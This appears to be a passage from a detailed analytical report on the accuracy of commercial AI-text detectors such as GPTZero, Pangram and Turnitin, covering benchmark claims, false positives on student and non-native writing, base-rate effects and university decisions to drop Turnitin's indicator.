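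### GPTZero's 95.7%

GPTZero later announced that it caught 95.7% of RAID's AI texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The announcement is undated but came after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is titled *GPTZero is Officially The Most Accurate Commercial AI Detector*, but in it GPTZero concedes first place to SpeedAI, a detector for the Chinese market. GPTZero also reported that every detector caught fewer AI texts when the texts were altered.

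This is a large gain on the 66.5% of January 2024, especially at a stricter false-positive rate. Much of it must have come from the non-chat models. Even if GPTZero now caught every text by a chat model, it would need to catch about 91% of the texts by non-chat models, up from 37%, to reach 95.7% overall. The 95.7% is a little uncertain because the test part has only 200 human texts of each kind. A 1% false-positive rate allows two errors in each kind, so one or two unusual texts can shift the threshold.

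GPTZero takes the result as a sign that its detector generalises, since it does "not prioritize" some of RAID's models and kinds of text in training. It may still have trained on the others, and it does not say whether it used RAID's labelled texts. GPTZero also reports over 99% after leaving out discontinued models such as GPT-3.5. Leaving out obsolete models is reasonable for a buyer, but dropping GPT-3.5 can't explain the increase. RAID's ChatGPT texts were generated by GPT-3.5, and GPTZero had already caught 99.4% of them in 2024 (at the looser 5% false-positive rate). The increase must come mainly from leaving out other models, which the announcement does not name.

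Tests on new texts help to separate real improvement from fitting to the benchmark. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, GPTZero missed only 2 of the 297 plainly prompted texts, which all came from models much newer than RAID's. Its success with current chatbots is therefore not just due to familiarity with RAID. But chatbot text was already its strength in 2024, and Epoch AI's test had no base models. The published results don't show whether GPTZero's improvement on base models is real or whether it learned the patterns of the few old models in RAID.

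### Jabarian and Imas's comparison

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (August 2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai's Turbo model and an open-source RoBERTa detector from the GPT-2 era. They declare no conflicts of interest. Like RAID, their test left out Turnitin and Copyleaks.

The dataset contains 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from old novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each human passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote one on the same topic and of about the same length. The dataset includes no student essays.

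For their main comparison, the economists chose the threshold for each detector and kind of text that maximized the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the kinds of text and AI models in each group.

| Passages | Error | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long: novels, résumés (about 790–970 words) | flagged | 0–0.5% | 0.1–0.3% | 0% |
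| | missed | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% | 0% |
| Medium: news, blogs (about 200–460 words) | flagged | 0.5–1.0% | 0–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| | missed | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% | 0–1.0% |
| Short: reviews (about 80–130 words) | flagged | 1.0–2.4% | 1.7–2.2% | 0.5–0.8% |
| | missed | 0.5–7.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.0% |

All three commercial detectors made more errors on short passages. The open-source detector flagged between 31% and 78% of human-written passages, depending on the kind of text, which makes it useless in practice.

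These are close to the best results each detector could have achieved, because the economists chose the thresholds on the same passages they then scored. Originality.ai benefited most. For novels, any score above 0.0032 counted as AI. With a threshold of 0.5 for all passages, it missed 16% of GPT-4.1's and 37% of Claude Opus 4's, while flagging only 0.1% of human ones. The detector could tell AI writing from human writing, but a user would have needed an extremely low threshold to benefit.

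A separate test used passages under 50 words. Originality.ai rejected some of them as too short, so the economists left it out. GPTZero missed up to 44% and Pangram up to 22%, but both figures come from news passages, where every rate is a multiple of one ninth, so the sample was probably nine texts. On Amazon reviews, where the sample was larger, GPTZero missed 1% to 13% and Pangram at most 1.5%.

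Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through the humanizer StealthGPT. Pangram then missed 0% to 5%, Originality.ai 2% to 21% and GPTZero 26% to 77%. GPTZero missed many long passages too, though it had missed no more than 3.2% of them before the rewriting.

### The policy cap

The economists propose that an institution first decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, a limit they call a policy cap. The institution then sets each detector's threshold to keep the false-positive rate within the cap, and chooses the detector that misses the least AI text. This is the same method as RAID's, except that the user chooses the rate. The paper's main cap is 0.5%, though the economists also tried one as low as 0.01%. The table gives the range of miss rates across the four AI models.

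| Cap on false positives | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 7.5–51.3% | 1.0–2.1% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.8–23.0% | 0.10–0.35% |
| 1% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.05–0.30% |
| 5% | 0.2–2.9% | 0–0.8% | 0–0.10% |

From these results, the economists conclude that only Pangram can meet a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. The sample is too small to verify the 0.01% row, because one error in 1,992 human passages is already a rate of 0.05%.

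GPTZero missed almost no AI texts when its false-positive rate was capped at 1% but missed all of them at 0.5%, because about 14 human passages evidently had the same top score as most of the AI texts. It flagged those passages, 0.71% of the human total, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A 1% cap allows 19 false positives, but a 0.5% cap allows only nine, and GPTZero could meet that cap only with a threshold so high that it flagged nothing. An institution that accepted a false-positive rate of 0.71%, which is within the company's advertised 1%, would have had a detector that missed less than 3% of AI texts.

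### GPTZero's objection

GPTZero objected that the economists had used the wrong field of its output. An appendix to their paper confirms that they used "average_generated_prob". According to the company, this field is the average of the AI probabilities of the individual sentences, and testers should use the separate probabilities for the whole document.

The objection matters most for the policy cap. If the document probabilities differ more finely from text to text, they might separate the 14 human passages from the AI ones and let GPTZero meet a 0.5% cap. The objection may also affect the humanizer test, for which the paper gives no threshold. In the main comparison, GPTZero's threshold for novels, blogs and résumés was 1.0. At that setting, a single human-looking sentence could lower a document's average enough to turn a detection into a miss. Using the wrong field probably had less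 effect on the ordinary miss rates, which hardly changed between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9.

GPTZero reran the original passages and counted its detector's default verdicts. It reports one false positive among the 1,992 human passages and 52 misses among the 7,968 AI ones, a detection rate of 99.3%. For Pangram, it reports one false positive and 85 misses. In the economists' data, at a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero had about 14 false positives and 109 misses, while Pangram had no false positives and 153 misses.

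However, GPTZero both read a different field and used its model of 18 December 2025, which did not exist when the economists ran their test. A fair check of the objection would use the right field with the model the economists tested. The Pangram labels appear to date from the original data collection, so the comparison is probably between a newer GPTZero and an older Pangram. GPTZero also counted Pangram's "Possibly AI" verdict as a detection, which helps explain why Pangram's misses fell from 153 to 85.

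GPTZero reports a detection rate of 81.3% for Originality.ai, the same as the economists' average at a threshold of 0.5. The re-run did not include a policy cap or the humanized passages, so it has no new figure to compare with GPTZero's miss rates of 26% to 77% on text from StealthGPT.

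## False positives in real student and academic writing

Jabarian and Imas's passages include no student essays, although students have the most to lose from a false positive. The most direct way to measure how often a detector wrongly flags student work is to run it on papers written before ChatGPT's release. In 2023, Turnitin did this with 800,000 papers, and outside researchers have since tested other detectors the same way.

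### Application essays from before ChatGPT

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each application included five essays of 250 to 500 words, which the researchers ran through GPTZero's model 3.9 and Pangram 3.1. They treated essays from the first three cycles as human-written, since the 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release.

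In those three cycles, GPTZero labeled at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants "AI" with high confidence. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3% of applicants with its "AI" label. The rates depend heavily on which labels count as a flag. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the three cycles.

| Labels counted as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with a flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
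| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

GPTZero's false positive rate per essay was about ten times as high when "mixed" and lower-confidence labels counted as flags. The count limited to high-confidence verdicts supports the company's promise that those verdicts are wrong less than 1% of the time. But GPTZero's own benchmark treats every verdict other than "human" as a flag, and by that rule model 3.9 wrongly flagged 1.0% to 1.6% of essays. That is at or slightly above the 1% the company promised in 2024, and far above the 0.08% it reports for the newer version 4.3b.

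GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector, and they thank Alex Adam, who co-wrote the company's benchmark, for helpful conversations. But the company did not choose the essays and is unlikely to have trained its detector on private applications.

The researchers cleaned the essays before the final run, removing headers, formatting marks and leftover essay prompts. The cleaning changed the labels of 1,015 essays across all six cycles, 865 of them from "AI" to something else. A teacher who uploads a document with the assignment question pasted at the top may therefore see more flags than these rates suggest.

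Two other archives gave somewhat higher rates. For *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2024), Davalos and Yin tested GPTZero and Copyleaks on 500 application essays that Texas A&M University received in the summer of 2022. They got the essays through a public records request, so the companies could not have trained on them. The detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 2%, in some cases with nearly 100% certainty. Turnitin declined to make its detector available.

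That is about 5 to 10 errors in 500 essays for Copyleaks, which reports 6 errors in 74,212 student essays for its 2026 version. The detector may have improved in two years, or the company's test essays may be easier to classify than the ones from Texas.

Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, ran GPTZero on 1,000 personal statements from the 2021–22 cycle. It rated 2.7% as more likely than not to involve AI, a threshold close to counting every verdict other than "human" as a false positive. By that standard, versions of GPTZero older than the one now sold had a false positive rate of roughly 1% to 3% on application essays.

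### Non-native English writers

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In March 2023 they ran seven detectors, including GPTZero and Originality.ai but not Turnitin or Copyleaks, on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and only two TOEFL essays were flagged by none.

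Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to predictable wording. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. The average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12% when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and rose from 5% to 57% when they had it simplify the American essays. The two groups also differed in age and in the task they were given, so first language may not explain the whole gap. But the rewriting experiment is good evidence that simple wording raised the scores.

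These results are weak evidence about the same companies' current detectors. In the archive of master's applications, Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero or Pangram wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. They don't report separate rates for these groups, and the strict labels produced at most a few dozen errors. That is too few to rule out a modest difference, though a gap like the one in 2023 would have been obvious.

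GPTZero reported in November 2026 that version 5.0 flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays. But Liang's team published the essays in 2023, so any company could have trained its detector on them since then. As with RAID, a detector that scores well on public texts may do worse on new ones. GPTZero credits its progress partly to adding "representative" datasets to its training.

 

GPTZero also trains a model to predict whether a text comes from a non-native writer, and passes that prediction to the detector. It says its 10,402 PERSUADE essays were held out from training but does not say the same of the TOEFL essays. Even if the detector had never seen them, finding no false positives in 91 essays would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.2%.

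GPTZero's other results are more informative because the samples are larger. It reports no false positives on 13,461 texts of at least 300 words by non-native writers, taken from five other collections. Those collections are also public, and the 300-word minimum excludes short texts, on which detectors make more mistakes.

The available comparison for Turnitin is older. Pangram cites a public evaluation by Turnitin, which GPTZero dates to October 2023, with false-positive rates of 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers on texts of at least 300 words. Both rates are above the advertised 1%, but they differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

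A 2026 systematic review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, gives a median false-positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers across six experiments, against 3.2% for native speakers. Readers can't apply that median to a current detector without knowing which detector versions the experiments tested.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, examined non-native academic writing on a much larger scale. They compared 135,389 documents from Wordvice, an English editing service where one of them works, with the versions its professional editors had corrected. About 105,000 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as the period before ChatGPT.

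The false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100% on the unedited texts from that period. Four methods based on simple word statistics (Log-rank, Log-likelihood, Entropy and GLTR) flagged almost everything. Two trained detectors, RoBERTa and RADAR, flagged 93% and 88%. Fast-DetectGPT, LastDE+ and MAGE flagged between 17% and 25%, while Binoculars and three others stayed below 1%. None of the 13 is a commercial product, so the results do not test the claims of GPTZero, Turnitin, Originality.ai or Copyleaks.

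The researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same threshold of 0.5 for each, so some of the worst rates may reflect an unsuitable threshold. They advise caution about the absolute figures. They also had no comparison group of native writers.

The effect of editing is easier to interpret because the author and content stayed the same. When human editors polished the English, MAGE's false-positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, but Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. Machine translation also led to false flags in Weber-Wulff and colleagues' 2023 test.

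### AI polishing and humanizers

Since ChatGPT's release, it has become harder to say what counts as a false positive. Karr and colleagues tested GPTZero and Pangram 3.2 on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. This result is just enough to support a false-positive rate under 1%, provided the companies had not trained their detectors on these long-published texts.

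Among the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, GPTZero flagged 8.9% and Pangram flagged 14.9%. These flags aren't necessarily errors, because the authors may have used AI. The rates varied widely by field. GPTZero flagged 1.1% of chemistry abstracts and 15.2% of theology abstracts, while Pangram flagged 2.1% and 26.6%. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary. But none of the older theology abstracts were flagged, so the field's usual style can't fully explain the newer results. More AI use is a likely reason for the increase, though the study can't confirm it.

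The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract, giving it only the abstract. GPTZero flagged 38% of the polished versions of the older abstracts and 49% of the newer ones. Pangram flagged 64% and 80%.

Whether those flags are errors depends on what "AI-written" means. If a polished abstract is still human work because the ideas and findings are human, the percentages are false-positive rates. If "AI-written" refers to the wording, the flags are correct and the detectors missed the remaining 20% to 62%. Karr and colleagues calculate the results both ways. Isley and colleagues explain that GPTZero's "AI" label covers human text that AI has rewritten, which matches the second definition.

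The second view better describes what a detector can measure, because the software analyzes only the wording. But a flagged student may not have broken the rules. The master's program prohibited AI writing help, so a flag on an AI-polished essay there would point to a real violation. At a university that allows AI editing, the same flag would be correct about the wording but misleading as evidence of misconduct.

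How much the AI changes a text also affects whether detectors flag it. Karr and colleagues present the polishing as a stand-in for permitted editing, but their prompt went beyond correcting grammar. It asked for better, more human-sounding prose and required at least some changes. Davalos and Yin found that Grammarly's options to "improve" an essay or make it sound academic could turn a rating of 100% human into 100% AI, while its spelling and grammar suggestions made only a marginal difference. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a similar result by Wang and colleagues, in which 97% to 100% of human-written letters passed as human before ChatGPT polished them and 75% to 85% were flagged afterwards.

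Karr and colleagues also put the AI rewrites through the humanizer Undetectable AI, after which more than 96% escaped both detectors. On these figures, a student who openly polishes an essay with AI is more likely to be flagged than one who disguises a wholly AI-written essay.

The result applies to one humanizer at one setting. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram missed no more than 5% of passages that a different humanizer, StealthGPT, had rewritten. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning. A student who submitted garbled text might attract attention even without a detector.

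### How many flags are wrong

A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know what share of flags are wrong, which the false-positive rate alone can't show. The answer also depends on the base rate, the share of the essays that really are AI-written. If b is the base rate, and F and D are again the false-positive and detection rates, then:

share of flags that are wrong = F(1 − b) / [F(1 − b) + Db]

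Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human essays and catches 85% of AI ones.

| AI-written essays | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 850 | 90 | 90 of 940 (9.6%) |
| 100 (1%) | 85 | 99 | 99 of 184 (53.8%) |

About the same number of honest students are flagged in both cases, but a flag is strong evidence in the first and more likely wrong than right in the second. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* cites a similar calculation by Bassett and colleagues (2026) that uses a 90% detection rate. The probability that a flag is correct ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how many students use AI, which the university doesn't know. By the formula, a flag is more likely wrong than right if under about 1.1% of essays are AI-written, and at least 95% likely to be right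 if more than about 17% are.

The base rate of AI use is now clearly high in some settings. GPTZero labeled 29.4% of the essays in the master's program's 2025 cycle "AI" with high confidence. If its false-positive rate was still no more than 0.3%, fewer than 1 in 100 of those flags were wrong. A supervised exam or a class with little AI use could be much closer to the 1% case.

The risk also builds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, an honest student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 4%.

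The errors may not be independent, because a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. Davalos and Yin describe Moira Olmsted, an autistic student who said she writes in a formulaic way and whose teacher told her that a detector had flagged her work more than once. *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (The Markup, 2023) reports that an instructor named Hahn noticed Turnitin flagging international students' work more often. If errors cluster this way, fewer than 33% of honest students will get a false flag, but some will get several.

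A rough check of the master's applications suggests that most false positives did not fall repeatedly on the same people. In 2020, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of essays by its loosest count. If the errors were independent, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one of their five essays flagged, and the actual share was 6.4%. The other two cycles show the same small shortfall. However, five application essays on different subjects are a limited guide to coursework, where a student may write the same kind of assignment every week.

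### Universities that dropped Turnitin's indicator

Several universities have switched off Turnitin's AI detector, and two of them published estimates of how many papers it would wrongly flag. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) multiplies the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022 by a false-positive rate of 1%, giving about 750. This estimate did not come from running the detector on those papers, which would have made a good test set because almost all of them must predate ChatGPT.

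Vanderbilt's other reasons were that Turnitin had switched the feature on with less than 24 hours' notice and no way to disable it, and had not explained in detail how it worked. The university also cited the evidence of bias against non-native writers.

Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, applies the same 1% to 148,547 assessments from autumn 2024 and concludes that Turnitin wrongly flagged almost 1,485. This figure is also a projection. It may be too high, because Davis applies the rate to every assessment when only human-written ones can produce false positives, and because Turnitin advertises a rate below 1%. It could also be too low if the true rate is higher, as in Wageningen's small test.

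The memo's one figure from actual cases is that 33% of the university's hearing-board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because a detector's result was the only evidence. This isn't a false-positive rate either, since the university does not accept a detector's result as sufficient proof, whether or not the student used AI. But it shows that instructors were bringing cases with no other evidence. The decision also caused difficulties for teachers. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) records concern about losing the software mid-semester and notes that some courses can't easily replace written assignments with in-person assessment.

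The University of Waterloo tested Turnitin's detector. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) reports that the detector labelled human writing as 100% AI more than once, but gives no sample size, so no rate can be calculated. Waterloo also cited the price as a reason for discontinuing it. Arcadia University let its Turnitin contract lapse in June 2026 because new terms allowed Turnitin to use student papers to develop AI products, and did not give accuracy as a reason.
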